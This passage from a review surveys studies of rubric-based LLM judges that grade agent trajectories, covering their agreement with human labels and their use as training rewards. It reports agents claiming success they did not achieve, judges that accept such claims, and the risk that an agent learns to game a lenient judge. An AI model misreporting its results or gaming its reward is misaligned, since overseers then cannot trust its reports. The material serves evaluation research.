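The generic rubric is a weak baseline. In a separate study of rubric quality, the generic dimensions were helpfulness, safety and fluency, which suit a chatbot. Experts rated how well each type of rubric covered what the tasks required, giving the generic dimensions 1.6 out of 5, the domain template 3.7 and the generated rubrics 4.1. The invoice dimensions are probably closer to the domain template than to the generic rubric.

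Generating dimensions improves the correlation over the template by 0.14 if the template version also used confidence weights, and by 0.07 if it didn't. Both figures are uncertain because of the filter, which discards trajectories without changing any scores. It could raise the correlation only if Ding calculated the correlation on the remaining trajectories, which would be a different set for each rubric.

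Results on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of repairs to open-source software, suggest that dimensions may not need to change from task to task. Ding generated one rubric from the benchmark's description and used it for all 300 trajectories. Its dimensions included repository navigation, code correctness and patch minimality. The scores correlated with test results at 0.77, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o without a rubric. AdaRubric also reuses one rubric for all tasks of the same type, and Ding reports no loss of quality from doing so. Choosing dimensions once for each domain may therefore capture much of the benefit.

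AdaRubric's grades were also more repeatable, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 across three runs on WebArena, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4o without a rubric. Averaging alone could explain this difference. If alpha behaves like an intraclass correlation, the mean of $n$ independent runs has a reliability of $n\alpha/(1+(n-1)\alpha)$, so averaging three runs of the judge without a rubric would raise 0.69 to 0.87. The differences between dimensions are more informative. Alpha was 0.91 for tool accuracy and 0.79 for correctness, which suggests that judges are more consistent about qualities they can observe directly in a step.

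Ding recommends using a judge once its alpha reaches 0.80, but a judge with repeatable scores can still repeat the same errors. In 50 cases where AdaRubric and the experts clearly disagreed, the most common cause (32%) was that AdaRubric gave too much credit for partial progress on long tasks with an all-or-nothing goal.

### Training on generated dimensions

Most of Ding's training experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of attempts and makes the preferred attempt more likely relative to the other. AdaRubric forms a pair when two attempts' scores differ by at least 0.5. Training on these pairs raised the agent's success rate on WebArena from 12.3% to 27.8%. Pairs chosen by Prometheus, an open model trained to grade with rubrics, gave 21.0%, and random pairs gave 17.4%. AdaRubric's advantage over Prometheus was 8.5 points on ToolBench, where agents chain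 calls to online services, and 7.7 points on AgentBench, a mixture of coding, operating-system and database tasks.

The filter contributed much of the improvement on WebArena. Without any filter, training on AdaRubric's pairs gave 21.7%, barely above Prometheus. A developer could apply the same filter to fixed dimensions, but the ablation suggests that the choice of dimensions would still matter, since the template reached 22.4% and the generated dimensions 27.8%.

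Ding also used the scores as a reward for PPO. After 5,000 rollout steps, success on WebArena was 30.2%, compared with 23.6% when the reward came from Prometheus. The other baseline was a single GPT-4 score, so this experiment doesn't compare generated dimensions with fixed ones in the same pipeline.

### Searching for a rubric and then freezing it

A developer can use known outcomes to find a good fixed rubric instead of writing new dimensions for each task. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called RubricForge, which starts from a generic, hand-written rubric. The judge grades four trajectories whose true outcomes are known, and a language model rewrites the rubric based on the ones the judge got wrong. RubricForge repeats this many times and keeps the rubric whose grades best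 match the true outcomes on a separate validation set. After that, the wording stays fixed and the judge grades without access to true outcomes.

Quinn and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks, τ-bench and WebShop. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline and checks the final database. WebShop gives a graded reward for buying a product that matches a request. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was both agent and judge. For τ-bench, the search produced five criteria: authentication, order verification, fulfilment of the request, error-free use of tools and clear communication. Agreement on the validation set rose from 17 to 20 of 26 trajectories. The table gives results on trajectories from tasks the search had not used.

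| | Generic rubric | RubricForge |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench: failures passed | 9 of 52 | 6 of 52 |
| τ-bench: successes passed | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| τ-bench: correct verdicts | 72.6% | 77.4% |
| WebShop: failures passed | 23 of 47 | 22 of 47 |
| WebShop: rank correlation with reward | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| WebShop: mean absolute error | 0.288 | 0.336 |

On τ-bench, RubricForge wrongly passed a third fewer failed trajectories than the other rubric, although Quinn and colleagues describe the reduction as about half. The two rubrics led to different verdicts on only three trajectories. RubricForge was right on all three, but there is a one-in-four chance that three such differences would all favour the same rubric if both were equally accurate, and the difference in agreement is not significant (p = 0.248).

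In one of the three trajectories, the booking tool returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. RubricForge correctly failed the trajectory, though the judge cited authentication as the main criterion. A correct verdict can therefore rest on the wrong criterion, which matters if a developer wants to train on the separate grades.

Neither rubric would have made this judge's scores a useful reward. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the reward signal depends on $J$, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A perfect judge would have a $J$ of 1, but on τ-bench $J$ was 0.03 with the generic rubric and 0.08 with RubricForge. A judge that marked every trajectory as a failure would have been right 83.9% of the time, with a $J$ of zero. On WebShop, RubricForge ranked purchases slightly better than the generic rubric, but its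 scores tended towards extremes such as 0.2 and 1.0. This made its absolute error significantly larger and could also produce more ties in GRPO.

Quinn and colleagues did not train an agent on the grades. Both rubrics stay fixed across tasks, so the experiment compares two ways of writing a fixed rubric and does not test whether keeping a rubric fixed helps. It does show that developers can base fixed criteria on observed errors instead of guesses.

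### Fixed dimensions with adjustable parts

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) fixes the dimensions and their weights but refines the instructions for grading them. It rebuilds coding tasks from real users' sessions with coding agents and grades the delivered software instead of the trajectory. Experts chose 11 dimensions partly from people's explanations of why they preferred one output over another. Missing or complete functionality came up in 58.5% of these explanations, and whether the code ran came up in 33.8%. The experts then weighted accuracy at 50%, code quality at 35% and user experience at 15%, based on how much they judged each to matter to users.

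Each dimension gets a grade of 0, 1 or 2. Shi and colleagues first revised the anchors until two human annotators agreed well. A third annotator then set reference grades after seeing the work and the first two annotators' grades. The judge disagreed with the reference grades too often when it used the same anchors, so the team rewrote its scoring points over several rounds. They added the evidence to look for, the boundaries between grades, and rules against penalising one defect under several dimensions. The team kept the dimensions, weights and reference grades fixed, so any improvement in agreement had to come from the changes to the judge's instructions.

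Agreement was still low after this work. On 56 pieces of software, the weighted average kappa between the judge and the reference was 0.173, compared with 0.542 for the human annotators. This comparison favours the human annotators because the third annotator had seen their grades. But the two annotators also agreed more with each other (0.341) than with the judge (0.144).

The judge was poor at telling adequate work from good work but much better at separating unusable work (a grade of 0) from anything higher, where it agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time, about the same as people. If its grades were used as a reward, they would therefore become less informative as the agent improved. Fixed names and weights keep the scores comparable, but they don't ensure that the judge measures what the names describe.

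The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (NorthCUA Team, 2026) describes a rubric for computer-use agents that combines task-specific criteria with fixed dimensions. The judge is an agent that can search the trajectory and inspect the files and applications that the evaluated agent left behind. Before any scoring, the system writes criteria based on the request, which the judge uses to grade what the agent accomplished. In one example task, a criterion is that the exported PDF should highlight overdue invoices. The judge also grades how the agent worked, using the same dimensions for every task: process quality, efficiency, and safety and side effects. It reports the cause of any failure and how certain it is.

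This split uses task-specific wording where tasks differ most and keeps the names "efficiency" and "side effects" the same for every task. The NorthCUA team uses the grades to select trajectories for the agent to imitate. They can require a high efficiency grade when collecting concise demonstrations and accept detours when collecting examples of recovery from mistakes. In reinforcement learning, however, programs that check the outcome provide the reward, so the agent's results don't test the mixed rubric as a reward.

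### Criteria that follow the agent's failures

A fixed rubric can stop separating attempts once the agent has learned to satisfy it. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds new criteria throughout training. For each task, a judge (GPT-5.4) proposes criteria from the instruction, then reads each of six attempts and adds criteria for the subgoals and failures it finds. It merges the proposals into one list for all six attempts. Adding criteria after reading the attempts gives up the protection of a rubric written beforehand, but the shared list at least prevents the judge from using different criteria for different attempts.

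The judge marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable. A pass counts as +1 and a fail as −1, and criteria that don't apply are left out of the average:

$$R_i=\frac{p_i-f_i}{p_i+f_i}$$

Here $p_i$ and $f_i$ are attempt $i$'s passes and fails. Before calculating the reward, Gandhi and colleagues drop any criterion that no attempt failed. This leaves the advantages unchanged if every criterion applies to every attempt, but it can change how the attempts rank if some criteria don't apply to some attempts.

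DRACO also decides which steps should receive the advantage. The judge cites the steps behind each verdict, and a step's quality $Q_j$ is the share of the verdicts citing it that are passes. A step without citations gets the average quality. If the attempt's advantage is positive, step $j$ gets the weight $v_j=Q_j$; if it is negative, $v_j=1-Q_j$. With $n_j$ tokens in step $j$ and $N$ tokens in all the steps together, the step's advantage is

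$$a_j=A_i\,\frac{N\,v_j}{n_j\sum_k v_k}$$

Attempt C exported a PDF but left the email in the drafts folder. If it had two steps of equal length, ordinary GRPO would give each an advantage of −0.17. If the judge passes every criterion citing the export and fails every criterion citing the email, the export step gets a weight of 0 and the email step a weight of 1. Their advantages become 0 and −0.34, so training discourages only the mistake. The total advantage over all tokens stays the same.

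Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. They compared evolving criteria with a fixed list of 21, each with and without step credit. The table gives success rates on AppWorld's normal and harder test tasks, and on a banking version of τ-bench, which they did not use in training. A scenario is a set of related tasks and counts as a success only if the agent solves all of them.

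| Reward | Normal tasks | Normal scenarios | Harder tasks | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 69.4 | 41.1 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| Program checks of the outcome | 80.0 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Static criteria | 81.1 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Static criteria, step credit | 81.9 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| Changing criteria | 82.1 | 64.9 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| Changing criteria, step credit | 85.3 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 20.4 |

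Without step credit, changing the criteria made little difference to success on individual tasks. It rose by 1.0 point on the normal tasks, or about two tasks out of 168, and fell by 1.2 points on the harder ones. With step credit, it rose by 3.4 and 2.1 points respectively. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that broad criteria rarely point to particular steps, leaving little credit to redistribute. That is plausible, but they repeated only the evaluations, not the training runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Training on random rewards also raised success on the normal tasks to 74.0%, a gain nearly a third as large as the full method's.

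This is a cleaner comparison than AdaRubric's, since the agent, judge and training settings stay the same. But unlike the static criteria, the evolving ones are specific to a task, draw on the agent's attempts, and change over time. Testing a rubric written once for each task and then frozen would have separated the effect of task-specific criteria from the effects of the other two differences.

The pass rates appear to favour changing criteria more than the success rates do. Agents trained on static criteria were passing about 95% of them within 25 training steps, while the average pass rate for changing criteria was 67% without step credit and 74% with it. Some of that gap arises because the judge looks for criteria that some attempt will fail and the method drops the rest. Attempts can also still differ in score when the pass rate is high. If each of 21 criteria passes independently 95%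 of the time, an attempt fails about one on average, and all six attempts in a group tie less than 1% of the time. Real verdicts aren't independent, but this may help explain why the static criteria still trained a good agent.

Changing criteria also make the reward useless as a record of progress, because a fall in the pass rate could mean a worse agent or harder criteria. Gandhi and colleagues avoided this problem by also scoring the DRACO agent's attempts on the static list, which it had not trained on, and it passed 91.3%. A developer who lets the rubric change can likewise keep a fixed one for monitoring.

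### Training the judge along with the agent

DRACO changes the criteria but keeps the judge model fixed, whereas *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains the judge. Its agents search a small set of text passages to answer questions that need several facts. At each step, a rubric model reads the history and the agent's latest action, writes three criteria and scores the action on each from −1 to 1. The step score $s_t$ is the mean of these three scores.

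Nobody labels the steps. Instead, training penalises the rubric model when a trajectory's step scores don't add up to the outcome $R$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\Big(\sum_t s_t-R\Big)^2$$

Suppose an agent makes two good searches and then gives a wrong answer. Scores of 0.4, 0.4 and −0.8 satisfy the rule, while scores of 0.8, 0.8 and −0.2 get a penalty of 1.96. But scores of 0, 0 and 0 also satisfy it, so the rule fixes the total but not how it is divided among the steps. The model has to learn the division from patterns across many trajectories and from its initial training on criteria and scores written by GPT-5.4. A second penalty keeps its criteria close to that original style, so that they don't become meaningless text that happens to produce convenient scores.

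To update the agent, Tian and colleagues sum the scores from each step to the end of the trajectory, then subtract the average total for steps at the same position. Late steps are therefore not penalised simply for having fewer scores left to add.

Unlike DRACO, ARCO limits how far the judge's standards can drift, because a program checks the answer. If the judge became more generous overall, its totals would exceed the outcomes and training would lower them. However, ARCO works only where a program can check the outcome.

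In one ablation, Tian and colleagues replaced the generated criteria with three fixed ones for each dataset. On 500 questions from HotpotQA, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 42.8% to 38.0% for an agent based on Qwen3-4B, and from 36.4% to 35.0% for one based on Llama-3.2-3B. On another dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, the Qwen agent's share fell from 65.2% to 63.8%. A difference of 1.4 points is only seven questions. The fixed criteria also had to cover both searches and final answers, so the test doesn't show how well one fixed list for each type of action would have done.

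The baselines provide some evidence in the other direction. Tian and colleagues tested three existing methods in which a frozen judge grades the whole trajectory. One generates a rubric for each question and keeps it fixed, another generates criteria from each trajectory, and a third updates a pool of criteria during training. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over three datasets and two agents.

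| Reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric for each question | 37.6% |
| Criteria written for each trajectory | 35.3% |
| Criteria that change during training | 35.2% |
| Outcome only (each of two methods) | 39.9% |
| ARCO | 42.2% |

The fixed rubric did best of the three in five of the six combinations. The methods differ in other ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the rubric, but it counts against the idea that a more adaptive rubric is always better. All three did worse on average than rewarding the outcome alone, which suggests that a judged rubric adds little when a program can check short factual answers.

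### Measuring drift in a dimension

Shan and Shao proposed measuring drift as one minus the correlation between original and current grades on a frozen set of responses. They had not tested the measure at the time. The four invoice attempts, originally graded 5, 4, 4 and 2 for correctness, can serve as a small frozen set.

| Change in the judge | A | B | C | D | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grade stricter on everything | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
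| Stricter about stray pages | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Believes D's claim of success | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1.23 |
| Gives everything a 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | undefined |

The measure detects the third change well, which reverses the order of some attempts and would damage the advantages. It misses the first completely, which matters for a pass mark or a chart of average grades but not for GRPO. In the last case, the grades no longer vary, so the dimension has lost all its signal, but the correlation is undefined and can't show this. A developer would therefore need to track the mean and spread of the grades as well.

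Random noise also produces apparent drift. If two runs of an unchanged judge correlate at 0.9, the drift measure will average about 0.1 when nothing has changed, so a developer should grade the frozen set twice at the start to find this baseline. With only four trajectories, the baseline would vary widely, so a useful set would have to be much larger.

The drift measure needs a dimension that persists, so it is easy to apply to Trace2Eval's 11 dimensions or NorthCUA's standing ones. DRACO's criteria may exist for only one group of attempts, so they have no original grades to compare. ARCO's criteria are also new at each step, but its step scores on frozen trajectories could be compared over time. Because ARCO's judge is supposed to improve, low drift would not be the goal, and the frozen set would also need human labels to distinguish improvement from deterioration.

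## Judges compared with human labels on agent trajectories

Several research groups have collected human labels for the trajectories of agents that browse the web or operate a computer, and compared judges' verdicts with those labels.

### Faults in generated rubrics

Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier, a judge for web tasks that uses a language model to write a rubric for each task. Early rubrics often included requirements the user had never stated. In one task, the agent had to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, then songs by its performers on Spotify. The rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, so the agent scored 5 of 9 points and failed. The same attempt scored 5 of 6 and passed under a rubric limited to the request.

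A rubric can also count one mistake several times. In another task, the agent had to find the members of two boy bands and the net worth of the one with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and then reported Timberlake's net worth. If the criteria depend on one another, the agent loses points for both the name and the figure. The Universal Verifier judges each criterion by the information the agent had at that step, so the agent loses points only for the name. The attempt still fails on outcome because the answer is wrong.

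Some criteria should count only under certain conditions. One user asked for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, or a statement that no flight was available. The rubric gives 4 points for the price, but only if a direct flight exists. There was a direct flight, and the agent earned 1 of those 4 points and 10 of 13 overall. Without one, the agent would have scored 9 of 9 on the remaining criteria. The condition depends on the airline's timetable, not on the agent's actions, so it should be the same for every attempt in a group if the judge reads the evidence consistently.

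The verifier writes its rubric from the task alone, because rubrics written with access to the trajectory tended to be lenient. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each. It scores the rubric once from the agent's actions alone and again with the screenshots, since a discrepancy may reveal a claim the agent made up. A separate pass looks for side effects, such as adding a product to the cart when the user only wanted to compare delivery times. The verifier returns a process score from 0 to 1, a yes-or-no outcome and a list of failures. For a typical trajectory with 47 screenshots and three criteria, this took 65 model calls.

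The optional vote over parallel runs repeats only the last scoring steps, not the writing of the rubric. This limits its value, since Rosset and colleagues attribute much of the instability they saw to randomness in rubric writing. With identical prompts, the verifier's kappa with human outcome labels ranged from 0.64 to 0.71.

### How closely the Universal Verifier matched people

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on two sets of trajectories from Fara-7B, a small web agent, and released both as CUAVerifierBench. In-house experts labelled 140 trajectories, and external annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled 106. The table compares the verifier's outcome verdicts with those of two older judges that use no rubric. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the final answer, while WebJudge reads the actions and the screenshots it selects as most relevant.

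| Judge | Model | In-house kappa | False positives | False negatives | Browserbase kappa | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
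| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

Much of the drop in false positives comes from the underlying model. When the older judges switch to GPT-5.2, they pass far fewer failed trajectories but also reject more successful ones. The verifier's higher kappa seems to come from its design, since it is still higher than that of both older judges when all three use the same model. However, the first author tuned the verifier over 32 rounds on the in-house set, so its kappa of 0.64 is probably too high.

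The kappa of 0.58 has a different weakness, because the Browserbase annotators settled those labels after reading the verifier's verdict and reasoning. They had first judged every trajectory blind. Against those blind labels, kappa was only 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62% of the attempts that the annotators had labelled successful. The published error rates imply that the annotators called about 28% of attempts successful when blind and about 16% after seeing the verifier's output, while the verifier passed about 14%.

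Of the 34 individual judgments that changed, 33 moved towards the verifier's. Some were real corrections. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest Porsche 911 that met certain conditions, until the verifier's output showed a cheaper one in the same results. But annotators may also defer to a confident, detailed explanation, and the study didn't test this by showing them deliberately wrong verdicts. The older judges' Browserbase scores were calculated with the same revised labels, which puts those judges at a disadvantage.

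The verifier's kappa with human labels was 0.39, lower than the 0.57 between two annotators judging blind, though each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 because there were so few trajectories. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. A judge could still score higher than 0.57. If the annotators' errors were independent, a perfect judge would have a kappa of about 0.75 (the square root of 0.57) with either of them.

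People agreed less about process than about outcome. To get a process label, Rosset and colleagues counted a rubric score of 0.8 or more as a success. With this cutoff, kappa was 0.36 between annotators and 0.43 between the verifier and the annotators' combined label. Agreement was better on the scores themselves, which correlated at 0.62 between annotators and 0.61 between the verifier and individual annotators. The annotators' scores differed by 0.21 on average, about the distance from the cutoff to a perfect score, so ordinary disagreement could easily change a label. The Eventbrite attempt, with 5 of 6 points, would have failed if it had lost one more point. A reward that uses the process score directly avoids this problem.

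Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gain in kappa to better rubrics, but this share is uncertain. They call the estimate anecdotal, and it rests on their reading of a development history in which each change built on the ones before it.

In a more controlled test, six other models scored trajectories first with their own rubrics and then with GPT-5.2's. The switch raised kappa by an average of 0.02 for outcome and 0.045 for process, less than the range between identical runs. If the instructions for writing rubrics are good, the choice of model to write the rubrics seems to matter little. But all the rubrics followed the improved instructions, so the test doesn't measure the value of removing invented criteria or repeated penalties.

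### Which way judges err

Sun and colleagues tested far more judges on a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, OSReward, contains 1,019 trajectories that agents from four model families produced on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. People labelled 440 of them as successes and 579 as failures. Each of the 27 judges read the agent's full text history and the last five screenshots, then gave a verdict.

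Accuracy ranged from 69.4% to 89.7%, and 23 of the 27 judges had a higher false positive rate than false negative rate. The strongest judges had nearly equal rates. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, passed 11% of failed trajectories and failed 9% of successful ones. At the other extreme, Qwen3-VL-30B passed 54% of failures and failed almost no successes. GPT-5.2, the model behind the Universal Verifier, was the strictest, passing 8% of failures and failing 27% of successes.

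Sun and colleagues had a vision-language model sort the judges' wrong verdicts by type and checked its labels by hand. Two-thirds of all errors were cases where a judge accepted an incomplete task. They report that this was every judge's most common error and made up at least 48% of each judge's mistakes. The 48% claim cannot be right for GPT-5.2. By their own error rates, it passed about 45 failed attempts and failed about 119 successful ones, so false passes of any kind were only about 27% of its errors.

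Sun and colleagues argue that judges accept unfinished work because they rely on the agent's own account. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions from the input lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 23% of verdicts. Changing the selection of screenshots altered only 5% to 7% of verdicts, compared with 6% to 9% when a judge was rerun with some randomness. But removing the reasoning alone lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, so much of the information judges take from the text is in the record of actions, which is legitimate evidence. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that judges depend on text than that false claims mislead them.

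*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges with expert labels on 1,302 web trajectories. In one trajectory, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then said it had succeeded, and a judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put the cereal in the cart and said so, but a judge counted this as a purchase.

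None of the 12 judges exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the attempts each one passed had failed. Precision depends on how many attempts succeed, and only about 27% did here, so these results are not necessarily worse than those on OSReward. For the most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, the figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 14% and a false negative rate of 17%. This judge was not lenient if leniency is defined as an unequal pair of error rates. It still overestimated how often agents succeeded, because there were many more failures it could pass by mistake than successes it could fail by mistake.

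On OSReward, GPT-4o judged 31% of failed attempts successful. The prompts and inputs differed from those in AgentRewardBench, but so did the mix of failures. Rosset and colleagues report that 70% of the failed attempts in AgentRewardBench ran out of steps. These failures are probably easier to recognise, because an agent that is cut off rarely gets to claim success. A judge's false positive rate therefore depends on the mix of failures as well as on the judge.

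The judge's error also depends on the agent. On the WebArena tasks, experts gave an agent based on GPT-4o a success rate of 42% and one based on Qwen2.5-VL 33%. The GPT-4o judge gave them 50% and 53%, which reversed their order. If one agent's style can earn more undeserved success than another's, an agent in training might raise its reward by changing its style.

Judges are most lenient on failed trajectories that look successful. Sun and colleagues collected 284 difficult cases, mostly ones on which their annotators had disagreed, into OSReward-Hard. The best judge scored 69.7% on this set, the same as marking every trajectory as a failure, and Qwen3-VL-30B caught only 1.5% of the failures. Judges were also more lenient on longer trajectories in the desktop benchmark OSWorld, where the false positive rate rose from 20% to 37% once trajectories passed 16 steps, although those labels came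 from OSWorld's programs rather than people.

Combining judges' verdicts does little to correct errors they share. A majority vote of three top judges beat the best single judge by only about one point. Quinn and colleagues tried to reduce false passes by searching for a better rubric, whereas Sun and colleagues trained a judge. They collected about 97,000 examples on which strong judges had agreed, then gave the model extra training on about 3,100 cases, mainly failures that resembled successes. Its false positive rate on OSReward fell from 40% to 14%, while its false negative rate rose from 1% to 13%. According to Sun and colleagues, the extra training mainly shifted errors from false positives to false negatives and barely changed the judge's ability to tell success from failure.

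### Grades finer than pass or fail

OSReward-Multi is a subset of OSReward for testing whether judges can grade the quality of successful attempts. Annotators gave each success separate grades of 0, 0.5 or 1 for efficiency (how direct the route was) and alignment (whether the agent kept to what the user wanted). For alignment, an accidental click with no lasting effect earns 0.5, and deleting an email that the user only asked the agent to read earns 0.

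Sun and colleagues reduced the three grades to two for the test. Only one attempt got a 0 for alignment, and they removed it as a safety matter, leaving 59 attempts at 0.5 and 380 at 1. For efficiency, they merged 0 with 0.5 when scoring the judges. OSReward-Multi therefore provides no evidence on how well judges use a third grade.

Even with two levels, the judges did poorly. Sun and colleagues calculated the share of attempts graded correctly at each level and averaged the two shares, so a judge that always gives the same grade scores 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 59% for alignment and 68% for efficiency. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best efficiency score, 71%, but scored only 48% for alignment. Scores can fall below 50% because a judge that wrongly fails a successful attempt gets no credit for its grades on that attempt. Most judges gave nearly every attempt the top grade for alignment.

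Sun and colleagues argue that judges can rank attempts better than these scores suggest but set their grades too high or too low. Such an error would do less harm in GRPO, which cancels out any shift shared by a whole group. The ranking results support their claim only modestly. When two successful attempts had different human grades, GPT-5.5 ranked the better one higher 66.7% of the time, counting ties as half and averaging over the two dimensions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

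The human labels may be part of the problem. Sun and colleagues report how often annotators agreed on the initial pass-or-fail verdicts, but not on alignment or efficiency. All three annotators gave the same verdict on 75% of trajectories, and pairs agreed on 83.3% on average. The paper gives a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797, but the ordinary formula can't exceed about 0.67 with two categories and that rate of agreement. People presumably agree even less about efficiency, which would limit how well any judge could score against their labels.

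One judge in AgentRewardBench rates each trajectory from 1 to 5 and passes those that score at least 4. Its precision was 52.5%, compared with 67.7% for a judge that used the same Llama 3.3 model but gave a yes-or-no answer. The five-level judge passed slightly more of the true successes (82% against 79%). It also read summaries of how each page changed, while the other judge read the final page, so the scale may not be the cause of its lower precision. A pass mark of 5 might have improved its precision, but Lù and colleagues kept the original pass mark of 4.

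Lù and colleagues also tested judges on side effects and repetition, and found large differences between the dimensions. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged repetitive behaviour, the experts agreed 78% to 93% of the time, depending on what the judge was shown. When it flagged a side effect, they agreed only about 7% of the time. Repetition is visible in the record, whereas recognising a side effect requires knowing what the user would have objected to. If a developer gives side effects a quarter of the reward, as in the invoice example, a judge like this one would add a lot of noise.

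More specific anchors might help with such judgments. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, study which values agents act on when two values conflict. Their judge grades each rubric item 0, 1 or 2, and every grade has its own description of observable behaviour, which human psychologists check. With item grades $y_\kappa$ and weights $w_\kappa$, the score for a value is

$$A=R\,\frac{\sum_\kappa w_\kappa y_\kappa}{2\sum_\kappa w_\kappa}$$

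where $R$ sets the top of the range. Dong and colleagues calculate this score separately for the two competing values and compare them. If the judge is equally generous to both, the generosity cancels in the comparison, but it still inflates each score.

### What a judge has to inspect

A judge that reads only the trajectory may never see the finished work. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, studied this with 24 investment-banking tasks in which agents produce spreadsheets, slides and documents. Two bankers judged each of the rubrics' 2,464 yes-or-no criteria, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The bankers' kappa was 0.82, compared with 0.57 for whole web trajectories. The tasks and annotators differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap is consistent with people agreeing more readily on narrow questions.

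Dücker and colleagues sorted the criteria into nine kinds by what a judge must do to check them. The table shows three judges' error rates on six of these kinds. AutoRubric reads only the trajectory, Archipelago reads text extracted from the changed files, and Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues built, is an agent that opens the files and runs code on them. The last row comes from 24 personal-assistant tasks, such as sending messages and booking appointments.

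| What the judge must check | Share of criteria | AutoRubric | Archipelago | Gandalf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a figure | 21% | 11.8% | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| Layout and visual style | 16% | 17.0% | 16.2% | 16.1% |
| Match a stated value | 16% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| Required sections and files | 13% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 4.9% |
| Trace a value across files | 9% | 14.1% | 14.5% | 15.4% |
| Accounting conventions | 5% | 16.2% | 13.0% | 10.9% |
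| All nine kinds, banking | 100% | 11.1% | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| All criteria, assistant tasks | – | 7.6% | 21.8% | 5.3% |

Opening the files helped most with accounting conventions and recalculated figures. It made little difference to visual style and did not help with tracing values across files, where the trajectory-only judge did slightly better. Extracted text worked well for documents but badly for the assistant tasks, where the judge needs to know whether a message was sent. The trajectory records that directly. A fourth judge, which followed a fixed procedure for inspecting the files, still made errors on 18.5% of the banking criteria.

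On the banking tasks, the trajectory-only judge also cost about eight times as much as Gandalf, because it reread the whole trajectory for every criterion. Gandalf grades many criteria in one session, so a long rubric doesn't need a separate call for each one. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on unmet criteria was highest with 16 criteria per session, at 0.880, compared with 0.858 with 64 and 0.870 with four. The cost rose from about $10 with 64 per session to $72 with four.

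Dücker and colleagues also tried adding general guidance about banking conventions to Gandalf's instructions. This made the judge stricter but no more accurate overall. The share of criteria it marked as unmet rose by 2.2 percentage points, and it caught more real failures but also raised more false alarms. A developer who looked only at the false positive rate would have mistaken this for an improvement.

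### Strict and lenient judges as sources of reward

Two judges with the same accuracy can provide quite different rewards. On OSReward, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were both right about 84% of the time or slightly less, but GPT-5.2 was strict and Gemini lenient (it passed 26% of failures and failed 4.5% of successes). Rad and colleagues' formula for pass-or-fail rewards gives the share of a perfect judge's advantage gap that each would preserve, if its errors were random:

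| Agent's true success rate | GPT-5.2 (strict) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 44% |
| 50% | 66% | 71% |
| 90% | 41% | 65% |

The strict judge is better while the agent rarely succeeds, because the lenient judge's false passes would outnumber the real ones. Once the agent usually succeeds, the lenient judge is better, because false failures become the larger problem. A developer might therefore want to change the judge's strictness as training progresses.

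However, the formula covers only random errors. An agent that learns to claim success more often could raise the false positive rate above the one measured on a fixed set of trajectories, and the lenient judge would then perform worse than the table shows.

Agreement with labels also depends partly on differences between tasks, as did the correlations between judges in Diks and colleagues' study. The Browserbase set and the banking set contain one trajectory per task, and OSReward has at most three per instruction, so none of them shows whether a judge can rank eight similar attempts at the same task. A better test would sample a group of attempts from one agent, have people rank them, and count how often the judge's advantages had the right sign.

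Even that would describe the agent only at the time the attempts were sampled. The studies with human outcome labels or judgments on individual criteria did not train agents on their judges' grades. Dücker and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, since they don't know whether a more accurate judge produces a better agent.

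## Training experiments on text tasks that vary the judge

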